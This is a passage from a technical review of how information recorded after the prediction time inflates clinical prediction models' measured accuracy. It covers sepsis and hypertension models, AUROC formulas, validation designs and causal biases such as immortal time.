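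The choice of patients accounts for some of it as well. Kamran and colleagues studied people admitted to hospital, where the median stay without sepsis was 86 hours. Wong and colleagues also included people who visited the emergency department and went home, and at two sites the typical visit without sepsis lasted about five hours. These patients are easy to tell apart from septic ones and have little time to reach a high score. Including them also helped the original model, whose AUROCs were between 0.65 and 0.84 before patients met the sepsis criteria.

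Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, show how much the mix of patients affects a model's AUROC. They ran a locally retrained copy of the new model during 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals, without showing its scores to staff. Its AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

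Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran and colleagues' test and reported no significant loss of performance before clinical recognition. This result depends on how they defined the start of sepsis. They mainly used Sepsis-3, a research definition that requires organ dysfunction and a suspected infection, and they inferred suspicion from a culture and antibiotics. In their version, sepsis began at the earliest qualifying culture or antibiotic. Using only scores from before cultures or antibiotics therefore excluded almost nothing, so the AUROC was almost certain to stay about the same.

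A lactate order can precede that starting point, and stopping before the order lowered the AUROC to 0.75. Dutta and colleagues do not discuss this fall in their conclusion. The fall may not measure the loss of clinicians' signals, because the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38 at the same time. Together, these changes suggest that the analysis now covered a sicker group in which sepsis was more common, as would happen if it kept mainly patients with a lactate order.

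Wong and colleagues also used Sepsis-3, so a patient counted as a case only if clinicians suspected an infection and treated it. They acknowledge this and note that the new model's alarms were live at all four sites. An alarm may have prompted staff to order the cultures and antibiotics that helped make the patient a case. They think the effect was small, because the share of patients with sepsis stayed in line with earlier years and the hospitals had already been using alarms from the old version.

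Choosing one score per stay may have lowered the old model's results, but it can just as easily inflate the new model's. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the version without local retraining on 31,951 stays. For septic patients they took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. This gave an AUROC of 0.86. When they instead calculated the AUROC separately for each hour of the stay, with sepsis in the next eight hours as the outcome, it averaged 0.62, and the number of false alarms per true alarm rose from 6 to 24.

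Tuttle and colleagues attribute the difference to how the single score is chosen, which requires knowing when sepsis will occur. Stays without sepsis had a median length of only 4.7 hours, so they had few chances of a false alarm, whereas the long uneventful stays in Kamran and colleagues' data had many. The hourly method also compares patients only with others at the same point in their stay, so the model's measured performance does not benefit from the fact that most sepsis appears in the first 12 hours.

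### Blood pressure drugs as predictors of high blood pressure

Treatment can also precede the recorded diagnosis by months. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year*, used the records of almost the whole population of Maine to predict who would receive a first diagnosis of hypertension. They trained a gradient boosting model on 823,627 people, with predictors from 2013 and diagnoses from 2014. They tested it on 680,810 people one year later and obtained an AUROC of 0.870. They excluded anyone diagnosed with hypertension before the outcome year.

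*Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* (2021), a letter from three critics in the same journal, responded that five of the top six predictors in the study's appendix were lisinopril, hydrochlorothiazide, enalapril, amlodipine and losartan, all common drugs for high blood pressure. The critics thought the model could be identifying people who already had hypertension but no recorded diagnosis, which a doctor could infer from the prescription alone.

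The journal invited the study's corresponding author to reply but received no response. In the original paper, Ye and colleagues come closest to a defence when they concede that some patients with hypertension may have had no recorded diagnosis. They give this as a reason the study underestimates how common the disease is, but do not connect it with the drugs.

Several points count in the model's favour. Every prescription was on record before the outcome year, so the model meets the rule on availability. The five drugs also treat other conditions, including heart failure, angina and fluid retention, so a prescription does not prove that the patient had hypertension. High ranks do not measure how much the drugs contributed to the AUROC. Age alone separated many patients, since 89% of the people in the lowest risk group were under 35, and among people aged 65 or over the AUROC was 0.744. The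 critics asked for a new AUROC without the leaked information but did not calculate one, because their own test was about mechanical ventilation in COVID-19 patients.

The timing of the diagnoses supports the critics. In the highest risk group, 21,050 people were diagnosed during the year, 8,788 of them (42%) in the first three months. If people had been developing the disease at a steady rate, about a quarter of the diagnoses would have fallen in that period. We would expect this excess if many already had hypertension and a doctor entered the code at their next visit. Some of the excess could also come from patients who were close to developing the disease and saw doctors often.

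If the critics are right, the problem is the label. The diagnosis code is dated after the prediction, but the disease began before it, so the model partly predicts when someone will record the diagnosis. That would be a reasonable task for a clinic that wants to find patients with missing diagnoses, but Ye and colleagues proposed using the scores to choose people for measures that prevent the condition. Those measures come too late for anyone who already takes drugs for hypertension.

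### Whether such signals are leakage

Researchers use "leakage" differently for these cases. Kamran and colleagues apply "label leakage" to predictions made after treatment has begun. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* likewise counts antibiotics started for sepsis as a subtle leak, even when treatment starts before the time of the label.

Davis and colleagues (2023), in *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care*, define label leakage as the contamination of a model's inputs with information about the outcome. They think the "no time machine" rule is too simple for avoiding it. Instead, they ask developers to consider the cadence, perspective and applicability of the predictions, and they give examples of appropriate and inappropriate leakage from real clinical models. They see accepting a leak as a trade-off that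 clinical and technical staff should weigh when they design and install a model.

In their ordinary sense, the three words describe real differences between the models in this section. The Epic software calculates a new score several times an hour, so its inputs soon include the staff's first reactions, whereas the hypertension model makes one prediction from a year of records. Perspective matters because a blood culture order, like the surgeon's note about going home, is new information only to staff who have not seen it. Applicability concerns which patients the score is for, since an early warning is of little use to patients already on treatment.

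*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* reserves the word "leakage" for information that was unavailable at the time of prediction. On this view, an order that staff have already placed is a valid input, and the accuracy it adds is valid too. But accuracy that depends on such orders does not show that the model works before clinicians recognise the illness. To show how much information clinicians' behaviour carries, the viewpoint cites a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays, in which models using only administrative data and records of staff activity performed nearly as well as published models built on full records.

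Both accounts agree that checking timestamps is necessary but insufficient, and that whether a predictor is acceptable depends on the model's intended use. Both would probably advise using a sepsis model that depends on blood culture orders to rank patients already under investigation, not as an early warning. They name the problem differently and propose different remedies. Davis and colleagues treat the problem as a property of the predictors, which developers may keep or remove. The viewpoint recommends keeping the predictors if they help, testing the model at the stage where staff will use it, and limiting claims about the model to that stage.

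The narrower use of "leakage" separates wrong accuracy estimates from correct ones that measure something other than early warning. A model that relies on discharge codes loses its accuracy at the bedside, but one that relies on blood culture orders should keep it at the same hospital, because the orders will be available. However, a hospital might read "no leakage" as a guarantee of early warning, which a check of timestamps cannot give. The distinction also weakens when a model moves to another hospital, because the signals it relies on are missing where staff order fewer tests or recognise sepsis late, and those hospitals most need help.

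### What a claim of early recognition requires

To show that a model works before clinicians recognize the condition, a researcher has to choose a proxy for recognition in advance and repeat the analysis with others, because each kind of proxy has its own weakness. The viewpoint groups the proxies as follows.

| Recognition proxy | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion in the notes | "suspected bile leak" in a ward-round note | staff may write it late or not at all |
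| Investigation | blood culture, lactate test, scan | may be routine screening |
| Treatment | antibiotics, transfer to intensive care | follows a decision already made |
| Documentation | diagnosis code, complication grade | may come days after the first concern |

None of these shows when a clinician first became worried. Unrecorded suspicion can still affect earlier entries, for example when a nurse checks a patient's temperature more often. Moving the cut-off also changes which patients remain, how common the outcome is among them and how far ahead the model has to predict. The viewpoint therefore warns against treating the difference between two AUROCs as the contribution of clinical judgment. This warning applies to the 0.15 difference in Kamran and colleagues' study.

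A stronger claim is that the model detected deterioration that was visible in the record before staff reacted to it. Testing this requires a reference standard that does not depend on what staff did. The viewpoint proposes that reviewers read each record as it stood at a series of times, without knowing what followed, and judge at each time whether the patient had already departed from the expected course. Records of patients who later had complications would be mixed with those of patients who did not.

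Suppose reviewers examine the invented patient's record every six hours. They find nothing unusual at hour 48 but see a clear deterioration at hour 54, and her doctors order the next lactate test at hour 60. An alarm at hour 57 would count as recognition three hours ahead of the doctors. An alarm at hour 40 would be a forecast, because there was nothing yet to recognise. An alarm at hour 51 would be ambiguous, because the deterioration became visible at an unknown time between the two reviews.

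The viewpoint presents this procedure without applying it to any data. The procedure would take a lot of clinicians' time, because they have to read many partial records. It also has to run while the model's scores are hidden from staff, because once an alarm can prompt a lactate order, the time of the order no longer shows when the doctors would have become suspicious on their own.

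## How large the inflation is and why ordinary validation misses it

In the studies described so far, later information raised the AUROC by about 0.02 to more than 0.1. The simplest kind of leak, a single yes/no entry, explains much of that range.

### One leaked yes/no entry

Suppose a model predicts death in hospital from the first 24 hours of data, and a researcher adds a column for whether the patient ever had a palliative care consultation. Every consultation took place after hour 24. The column is "yes" for a share $s$ of the patients who died (the cases) and a share $f$ of those who survived (the controls). The model's AUROC before the column is added is $A$. Consultations are much more common among cases, so the model with the column ranks every "yes" patient above every "no" patient, and it orders patients within each group by their original scores.

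The AUROC depends on four kinds of case-control pair. The calculation assumes that the column and the original score are independent within cases and within controls.

| Case has the entry | Control has the entry | Share of pairs | Probability that the case ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | $s(1-f)$ | 1 |
| yes | yes | $sf$ | $A$ |
| no | no | $(1-s)(1-f)$ | $A$ |
| no | yes | $(1-s)f$ | 0 |

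Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{leaked}} = s(1-f) + A\,[\,sf + (1-s)(1-f)\,]$$

With $A = 0.70$, $f = 0.01$ and $s = 0.5$, the AUROC is $0.495 + 0.70 \times 0.50 = 0.845$. If 80% of the cases have the entry, it is 0.936. When the model is used at the bedside at hour 24, the column is "no" for every patient, so every pair falls in the third row and the AUROC returns to 0.70.

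If no control has the entry, the formula reduces to $A + s(1-A)$. The leak then raises the AUROC by a share $s$ of the gap between the model's true AUROC and a perfect score, so the same leak adds less to a better model.

| Share of cases with the entry ($f = 0.01$) | Leaked AUROC if $A = 0.70$ | Leaked AUROC if $A = 0.90$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.754 | 0.913 |
| 50% | 0.845 | 0.945 |
| 80% | 0.936 | 0.977 |

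The independence assumption probably makes these figures too high for a real consultation column. Doctors call in palliative care mostly for patients who already look very ill, and the original score may rank many of those patients near the top even without the leak. The calculation also assumes that the model learns as much from its legitimate predictors as it would without the column, but the experiment described below suggests that this assumption can be badly wrong.

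### Rare outcomes

The AUROC can make a leak look small when the outcome is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients die, and a leaked entry marks half of the deaths and 1% of the survivors. If the model ranks the marked patients first, its top 20 or so include 10 who died. A model with an AUROC of 0.70 and no leak would find about two deaths in its top 20, if the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. The area under the precision-recall curve differs greatly between these two models. The AUROC is less sensitive to the difference because it gives equal weight to every pair of a patient who died and one who survived, and most pairs involve survivors far down the ranking.

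In the MIMIC admissions described earlier, Bao and colleagues found that late fields raised the area under the precision-recall curve far more than the AUROC. They found the same pattern in 1,793,961 admissions to 12 Chinese hospitals, where 0.52% of patients died. One model there had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.28 with the late fields and 0.14 when refitted without them. They treated diagnoses flagged as present on admission as available, a practice that Ramadan and colleagues reject, so the 0.14 may still reflect some leakage.

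The area under the precision-recall curve also rises with prevalence. An entry found in the records of half the cases and 1% of the controls raises the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.845 at any prevalence. But the share of patients with that entry who are cases is 85% when the prevalence is 10%, 51% when it is 2% and 21% when it is 0.52%. Bao and colleagues therefore compare the area under the precision-recall curve only between two versions of a model on the same data.

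### Risks that are too low

The leak also distorts the predicted risks. Suppose 10% of patients die, and the entry appears in the records of half of those who die and 1% of those who survive. Among 1,000 patients, 50 who died and 9 who survived have the entry. The remaining 941 include 50 deaths, so a well-fitted model gives patients without the entry an average risk of about 5%. When the model is used in care, no patient has the entry yet, so it predicts only a little over half of the deaths that will occur.

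The missing entry multiplies a patient's predicted odds of death by $(1-s)/(1-f)$, which is about 0.5 here. An alarm set at a predicted risk of 10% will therefore sound only for patients whose true risk is 18% or more. If the entry marks 80% of the deaths, the true risk has to reach about 35%.

A calibration check on leaked test data would not reveal the error. The model predicts a risk of 85% for marked patients and 5% for unmarked patients, and the observed death rates are about the same. Both groups pass the check, although no patient will be marked when the model is in use.

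In this simple case, the hospital could correct the risks by recalibrating the model on data without the leak, since every patient's odds are too low by the same factor. The recalibrated model would still rank patients as the original model does, with an AUROC of 0.70.

### Four pairings of training and test data

A researcher can build both the training data and the test data with or without the late entries, which gives four possible results.

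| Training data | Test data | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | How a properly built model would perform in use |
| Leaked | Leaked | What a study with the fault reports |
| Leaked | Clean | How the faulty model would perform in use |
| Clean | Leaked | Nothing a hospital would encounter, but useful for diagnosis |

Most studies that measure leakage compare the top two rows by removing the late predictors, training a new model and reporting the difference in performance. That difference is how much a faulty study overstates what a sound model could achieve. A hospital that installs the faulty model gets the performance in the third row, which can be worse than either. Sherman and colleagues measured this kind of performance for prediction times by testing a model trained on event-indexed examples on forward-counted ones.

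### The EHR2Trace experiment

Yang and colleagues ran all four pairings when they evaluated EHR2Trace, the conversion software described earlier. They used data from 131,007 MIMIC patients, taking each patient's first qualifying admission of at least 72 hours. The outcome was a recorded death no later than one day after discharge, which occurred in 4,185 patients (3.2%). They trained a logistic regression on 104,858 patients and tested it on 13,052 others. Its predictors were counts of the codes in each record, including codes from earlier admissions.

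They kept the labels, patient split, model type and fitting procedure the same, and changed only the rule for including entries. Rule A was their usual filter on both event time and availability time, and rule B used event time alone. Rule C assigned all of the current admission's diagnoses to the moment of admission, as happens when someone converts a diagnosis table without dates. They fitted a separate model under each rule at four prediction times.

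| Prediction time after admission | Trained and tested under A | Trained and tested under C | Trained under C, tested under A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0.829 | 0.965 | 0.642 |
| 12 hours | 0.839 | 0.969 | 0.660 |
| 24 hours | 0.854 | 0.967 | 0.669 |
| 48 hours | 0.863 | 0.963 | 0.694 |

At six hours, the model trained on backdated diagnoses had an AUROC of 0.965 on test records with the same fault and 0.642 on test records filtered by availability. The model and patients were the same, so the drop of 0.323 (95% interval 0.295 to 0.352) comes entirely from the test rule. The model trained under rule A scored 0.188 higher on the same filtered records. A study that compared only the two matched designs would have reported an inflation of 0.136, less than half the drop a hospital would see after installing the faulty model.

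The area under the precision-recall curve fell even more steeply. At six hours, the model trained on backdated diagnoses scored 0.654 when tested on backdated diagnoses and 0.071 when tested on filtered records. The model trained and tested under rule A scored 0.222, and a random ranking would score about 0.03.

The single-entry formula predicts no loss from training on leaked data because it assumes that the legitimate predictors keep their proper weights, which they evidently did not in this experiment. A likely reason is that the same code can enter the count from an earlier admission or from the current one. Under rule C, the model learns a weight for respiratory failure that reflects a current episode, then applies it to patients whose episode was two years ago. The remaining pairing fits this explanation. The model trained under rule A scored only 0.721 on backdated test records, although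 those records contained more information about who would die.

Scores under rule C also barely changed with the prediction time, because the model had the complete list of diagnoses at both hour 6 and hour 48. Scores under rule A rose steadily as the record grew. A researcher should therefore suspect leakage when a model predicts death equally well at any point in the stay.

Late laboratory results mattered much less than the backdated codes. When Yang and colleagues tested the models from rules A and B on records filtered by availability, the AUROCs differed by at most 0.012. But the predictors were counts, so a late result showed only that staff had done the test. A model that used the test values might have gained more from late results.

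Rule A also used later information, because it included only patients whose stays lasted 72 hours, which nobody can know at hour 6. All three rules shared this fault, so the comparison between them is fair, but the 0.829 is uncertain as an estimate of performance on all admissions.

Yang and colleagues also had to assume the availability time of 11.3% of timed MIMIC entries, and rules A and B are the same for those entries. Their software gives each row one availability time, although staff may fill in its fields on different days. In one of their example histories, a record of a dispensed drug dated hour 12 passes the filter at hour 44 with the status "Discontinued via patient discharge". The patient stayed for 75 hours, so that status must have been entered after hour 44.

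General data-quality checks may miss such faults. Yang and colleagues planted 28 faults in converted data, including some unrelated to timing, and their own 55 checks found all of them. The Data Quality Dashboard, a standard tool for data in the OMOP format, found five of the nine faults that reached an OMOP table. The other 19 were in data that the tool does not examine or that the researchers did not test it on.

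### Ventilation and intensive care outcomes

*Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, the letter about the hypertension model, also reports a test that predicted admission to intensive care among COVID-19 patients. The test compared predictions made with and without a variable for mechanical ventilation, which usually begins only after that admission. With the variable, the AUROC was 0.76 and 49% of the patients the model flagged went to intensive care. Without it, the figures were 0.64 and 17%.

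An AUROC of 0.76 is ordinary for a clinical model and would not make a reviewer suspect leakage. By the formula above, the ventilation variable had about the same effect as an entry that marks a third of the cases and no controls. The letter doesn't give the number of patients or any confidence intervals, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Cifci, Öney and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Adaptive Graph Fusion Network for Mortality and Complication Prediction in ICUs*, predicted six outcomes in the eICU database, including death, sepsis and cardiac arrest. They removed every entry made after the outcome began, and their model's AUROC averaged 0.91 over the six outcomes and reached 0.96 for death. To test whether the removal mattered, they also ran a version that kept those entries. Its AUROC exceeded 0.98, a score that would have attracted attention.

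Cifci and colleagues do not pair the two versions outcome by outcome, so the gain could be small or large. Their cleaner version also still leaks because of when it makes predictions. It removes entries after the outcome but keeps everything up to the moment of death for patients who died, so the model can use treatments from their last hours. The gap between the two versions therefore understates the total effect of later information.

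### Why data splits do not expose the leak

Researchers normally validate a model on patients they did not use for training, which detects a model that has memorised its training patients. Temporal leakage is a different fault, in which the extraction code takes entries from a patient's own record that were made after the time of prediction. If the same code builds the training and test data, both contain these late entries, however the patients are split.

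With a random split, the shares $s$ and $f$ differ between the training and test sets only by chance, so the test score accurately estimates the leaked AUROC. Cross-validation repeats the split and averages the results, which estimates the same quantity more precisely. Cifci and colleagues carefully kept each patient in one fold and fitted the scaling, the gap-filling and the network of similar patients on training patients only. These steps stop information passing between patients, but it can still pass from day 5 to day 2 of the same patient's stay.

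Splitting by calendar year is stricter, but few studies do it. *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* reviewed the 23 papers at a 2022 conference on machine learning in health and found that 21 ignored time when dividing the data, while the other two were unclear. Of 14 studies in the journal *Radiology* that trained or evaluated a model, 13 also ignored time. A calendar split tests whether a model still works after practice has changed. But coders finalise diagnoses after discharge in every year, so a model that relies on those diagnoses performs well on later patients too. The hypertension model did well on the following year's data, even though its top predictors were blood pressure drugs.

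Ramadan and colleagues also held out the latest admissions, and their models built on discharge codes still scored above 0.97. But their split may have been less strict than it sounds. Uddin and colleagues explain that MIMIC shifts each patient's dates by a random amount and gives only a three-year period for the real dates. Unless researchers use those periods, splitting by the recorded date is close to splitting patients at random.

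Tracking performance over many years has the same limitation. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* examines changes in MIMIC data from 2008 to 2019 and predicts death in hospital from the diagnosis and procedure codes of the same admission. Such a study can show that a model's scores change when a hospital replaces its coding system, but not that the codes were unavailable when the prediction was due, because this was true in every year.

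Testing a model in another hospital reproduces the leak if researchers prepare both data sets in the same way, even though this is usually considered the most demanding form of validation. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based in-hospital mortality prediction*, trained models on 9,433 MIMIC-IV patients and tested them on 6,279 patients from MIMIC-III and 6,464 from eICU. The inputs included diagnosis codes from the same admission whose outcome the models were meant to predict, and all three data sets went through the same preprocessing. The best model had an AUROC of 0.95 in internal validation. External results varied between the databases, which Yan and colleagues treated as a question of generalisability.

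MIMIC-III is also a weak external test, because it comes from the same Boston hospital and covers 2001 to 2012, which overlaps with MIMIC-IV's 2008 to 2019. The eICU data come from other hospitals, but a lower score there would not reveal leakage. If the entry in the formula marks half of the deaths in the original hospital but 30% in the new one, because the new hospital codes less thoroughly, the leaked AUROC falls from 0.845 to 0.784. Researchers would probably attribute the fall to differences between the patients and report that the model had transferred fairly well, although its AUROC in use would be 0.70 at both hospitals.

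An audit of the predictors revealed the length-of-stay leak in Uddin and colleagues' earlier model. In their new study, they built the MIMIC and eICU data with identical code, so if they had left length of stay in that code, the model would also have received it in all 205 external hospitals.

Exposing the leak requires a second version of the same patients' data, produced in a different way. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021) compares the performance of a model already running in a hospital on data collected live between July 2020 and June 2021 with its performance on data for the same period that the research code extracted afterwards. Because the period is the same, any difference must come from how the data were produced rather than from changes in the patients. The live system may not yet have had some entries, or the two systems may define or store a variable differently.

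### Comparing the measurements

AUROC gains from different studies cannot be compared directly, because the same leak adds less to a better model. They can be compared roughly by the share of the gap to a perfect score that each one closes. Bao and colleagues found a gain of 0.07 in MIMIC, which would close 70% of the gap for a model that starts at 0.90 and 23% for one that starts at 0.70.

| Late information | Outcome | AUROC without it | AUROC with it | Share of distance closed |
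|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis codes dated to admission | Death | 0.829 | 0.965 | 80% |
| Mechanical ventilation | Intensive care admission | 0.64 | 0.76 | 33% |
| Total length of stay | Death | 0.834 | 0.853 | 11% |

The order is plausible, since a full list of final diagnoses reveals far more about a stay than its length does. The exact percentages are less reliable because the outcomes, patients and types of model differ between rows. The last row also comes from Uddin and colleagues' older model, which they changed in another way at the same time.

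All three rows compare a model trained and tested with the late information to one trained and tested without it. Only Yang and colleagues also tested the model trained with the late information on clean records. For the other two, the drop in performance in actual use could be larger than the table suggests. The fall from 0.87 to 0.62 that Kamran and colleagues report for the Epic sepsis model measures something else, because they kept the same model and changed which of its scores counted.

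Researchers therefore cannot correct a published AUROC by subtracting a typical amount for leakage. The correction depends on how often the late entry appears among cases and controls, and on how well the model would have performed without it, which a study with leakage does not report. To calculate the correction, researchers need the original records and their timestamps.

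## What leakage does to causal interpretation

Researchers often publish a model's coefficients or importance scores beside its AUROC, and readers tend to treat the leading predictors as risk factors that doctors or patients could act on. A coefficient measures only the association between a predictor and the outcome when the other predictors are held constant. If the predictor includes entries from after the prediction time, the outcome may have produced those entries, and readers can mistake a consequence for a cause. In Ramadan and colleagues' model, a palliative care code has an odds ratio of 98. Few readers would conclude that palliative care kills patients, but it is easier to make the same mistake about a painkiller or chemotherapy.

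Authors as well as readers mistake predictors for causes. *Prediction or causality?* (Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 180 observational studies from leading journals in six medical fields. Of the 47 prediction studies, 14 (30%) interpreted their predictors as causes, often by suggesting that patients change the modifiable ones. One study that presented a dementia risk score concluded that a high body mass index was protective. Overall, 26% of the 180 studies confused prediction with causal research in some way. The figure was 80% in *Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature* (2025), which covers 40 articles on HIV and drug-resistant tuberculosis and was not limited to leading journals. Neither review checked when the predictors became available, so their figures don't show how many of these misreadings involve leakage.

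### Reverse causation

In reverse causation, the outcome or its approach causes the predictor. In the diagrams below, an arrow runs from a cause to its effect.

approaching death → drugs for pain and breathlessness

Patients who received these drugs died more often, but the coefficient is the same whether the drugs contributed to the deaths or approaching death led to the prescriptions. Aggregating the whole record makes it likely that readers will mistake one for the other, because the summary includes the last days of life. *Drug Repurposing for Cancers With Limited Survival* (2023), a study protocol, excludes drugs prescribed in the three months before death to address this problem.

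However, researchers count that three-month exclusion back from the outcome, so a patient who dies at month 4 keeps only the prescriptions from before month 1, while a survivor may keep all of them. Unless the researchers trim survivors' records in the same way, a drug with no effect will appear less often among those who died and look protective.

Excluding data recorded after the prediction time is safer, since a death at month 4 cannot have caused a prescription at month 1. But a disease can exist long before anyone records it, and it can influence correctly dated entries made in the meantime.

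### Early symptoms that prompt a drug

Protopathic bias occurs when doctors prescribe a drug for the first symptoms of a disease that nobody has diagnosed yet.

undiagnosed disease → early symptom → drug

undiagnosed disease → recorded diagnosis

A drug prescribed for an early symptom of a disease can seem to cause the disease, because the prescription comes before the diagnosis. *The problem of "protopathic bias" in case-control studies* (1980) describes this bias in research on oestrogens and cancer of the womb lining. About 10% of the women who had taken oestrogens said their doctor had prescribed them for bleeding, which can be an early sign of that cancer.

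*Prediagnostic prescription patterns in pancreatic cancer* (Morel, Walter and colleagues, 2026) used the prescriptions of 12,990 English patients over the five years before their diagnosis to estimate when prescribing began to rise above its earlier trend. The estimate left out the last two months before diagnosis, when doctors may already have been investigating a possible cancer.

| Drug | Start of the rise, months before diagnosis |
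|---|---|
| Insulin | 19 |
| Other drugs that lower blood sugar | 13 |
| Drugs for acid reflux | 7 |
| Opioid painkillers | 7 |

The number of patients who received insulin for the first time rose from 99 in the second year before their pancreatic cancer diagnosis to 245 in the last year. Morel and colleagues attribute the rise to diabetes that the tumour itself induces. They studied only people who developed the cancer, so they cannot say how often people without it receive the same prescriptions. A study that compared the two groups would probably find that insulin and reflux drugs predict pancreatic cancer. That finding would be correct, but it would be a mistake to advise patients to avoid the drugs because of it.

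This is the same problem as with the blood pressure drugs in the hypertension model, and filtering on availability time does not fix it. Researchers usually add a lag, for example by ignoring cancers that appear within a year or two of the first prescription. A one-year lag would cover the rise in reflux drugs but not the rise in insulin.

*Reverse causation bias* (Øland, Ranch and colleagues, 2024) simulates how large the error can become. The paper also uses its title term for protopathic bias. Doctors try tacrolimus ointment for eczema when steroid creams fail. A rare skin lymphoma can look like eczema for years, and it responds less well to the creams. In the simulation, neither treatment had any effect on the lymphoma. Doctors at first mistook 75% of the lymphomas for eczema and took a median of 4.4 years to correct the diagnosis. A quarter of these misdiagnosed patients moved on to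 tacrolimus, compared with 5% of the patients who had eczema.

The median hazard ratio was 3.09, so users of the harmless ointment seemed to develop lymphoma at about three times the rate of people on steroid creams. When 20% of the true eczema patients also moved on to tacrolimus, the ratio fell to 1.14, because switching was no longer a strong sign of misdiagnosis. The simulation shows that the bias alone could produce a strong association, but not that it explains any association in real patients. Øland and colleagues work for LEO Pharma, which sells tacrolimus ointment and would benefit from that explanation. They warn that a lag shorter than the diagnostic delay leaves much of the bias in place, while a longer one may remove a true effect.

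### Adjusting for a step on the causal path

Leaked predictors can also hide a real cause. Suppose that infection leads to death only by causing shock.

infection → shock → death

In a hypothetical cohort, 400 of 1,000 patients with an infection go into shock, compared with 100 of 1,000 without one. Half of the patients in shock die, as do 5% of the others. In total, 230 infected patients and 95 uninfected patients die, so infection multiplies the risk of death by 2.4. If the researcher adds a column for whether shock occurred at any point in the stay, the model compares infected and uninfected patients who both had shock, or who both did not. Infected and uninfected patients have the same mortality within each of those groups, so the coefficient for infection drops to zero, and a reader would wrongly conclude that preventing infections saves no lives.

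Statisticians call shock a mediator here because it transmits the effect. None of these patients was in shock at admission, so a model that followed the availability rule could not have included the column. But the rule does not exclude every mediator. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) discusses a British analysis of more than 17 million adults in which smokers appeared less likely than non-smokers to die of COVID-19. This was probably due in part to the model also including respiratory diseases, which smoking causes and which were recorded beforehand. The original researchers had warned against a causal interpretation, but French policymakers nearly left smokers out of measures to shield vulnerable people.

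### Immortal time

Some entries can appear only in the records of people who lived long enough to get them. Immortal time is the part of the follow-up that patients must survive to meet the researchers' definition of one of the groups.

Suppose doctors plan to give a drug to half of 1,000 patients, starting at month 6. The drug does nothing, and 20% of the surviving patients die in each half-year. By month 6, 200 patients have died, 100 of them from the half due to receive the drug. The remaining 400 in that half start it, and 80 of them die by the end of the year. A researcher who uses the finished records to group patients by "ever used" counts those 400 as users and the other 600 as non-users. The non-users include all 200 patients who died before month 6 and 80 who died later.

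| Comparison | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it | Ratio of risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ever used", over the whole year | 80 of 400 (20%) | 280 of 600 (47%) | 0.43 |
| Six months, users from month 6 and the rest from month 0 | 80 of 400 (20%) | 200 of 600 (33%) | 0.60 |
| Six months, everyone alive at month 6 | 80 of 400 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 1.00 |
| The plan at month 0, over the whole year | 180 of 500 (36%) | 180 of 500 (36%) | 1.00 |

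The drug appears to prevent more than half of the deaths in the first comparison. A logistic regression with "ever used" as its only predictor would give an odds ratio of 0.29. The drug seems to work because the 100 patients who died before they could start it are counted as deaths among patients who never used it.

survival to month 6 → use of the drug

survival to month 6 → survival to month 12

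Yang, Burgess and Schooling (2025), in *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs*, draw this diagram for the question of whether winning a Nobel Prize prolongs life. Scientists must survive until the award to win it, so survival is a common cause of winning and of a late death. They point out that removing the immortal months from the winners' follow-up does not remove the bias. In the second row of the table, starting the users' follow-up at month 6 removes the half-year in which they could not die, but bias remains because the comparison group still contains people who died too early to become users.

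Defining treatment by a count causes the same problem. *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries* (Hernán, Sauer and colleagues, 2016) describes a study that counts people as aspirin users if they filled at least three prescriptions. If that takes a year, every user has survived a year, and aspirin will appear to lower mortality even if it has no effect.

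Real analyses have been wrong by similar amounts. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of methods on the same question about chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. An analysis with immortal time gave a hazard ratio for death of 0.56, which would be a large benefit, while one that imitated a trial gave 1.12, with an interval that included no effect. The paper also cites a review of 200 observational drug studies, over 75% of which had at least one avoidable bias from misaligned starting times. In *Target trial emulation to evaluate the effect of immune-related adverse events* (2024), patients with advanced urothelial cancer, most often of the bladder, seemed to do better if they had side effects from immunotherapy, but the association was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for immortal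 time.

Reverse causation usually makes a treatment look harmful, and immortal time makes it look protective. An "ever used" column computed from the whole record can contain both biases, so the sign of its coefficient is weak evidence about the drug's effect.

### Lipoprotein(a) and olive oil

Timing can distort an association even when no entry was recorded after the outcome. Yuan and colleagues, who ran the childbirth prediction experiment, also examined two published findings about heart attacks.

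One example concerns lipoprotein(a), a blood protein. Researchers had compared its levels in people who arrived at hospital with a heart attack and people who had not had one. Yuan and colleagues asked how strong the association would have been if the measurements had come from arbitrary earlier moments. They had no earlier measurements, so they simulated them. For each simulated heart attack patient, they drew a value at the time of the attack from the published distribution and a starting value for a time when the person was still healthy. They joined the two values with a curve, picked a random point on it and estimated the association again.

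| Assumed path from the healthy value to the final one | Association, as a share of its reported size |
|---|---|
| Gradual rise | 0.17–0.64 |
| Sudden rise in the first 10% of the period | 0.81–0.90 |
| Sudden rise in the first 0.1% of the period | about 1.00 |

If the protein rises in a straight line, a random point is on average halfway up the rise, so about half of the difference between the groups remains (0.52 in one simulation). If the protein jumps at the start, nearly every random point already has the final value, so the difference barely shrinks.

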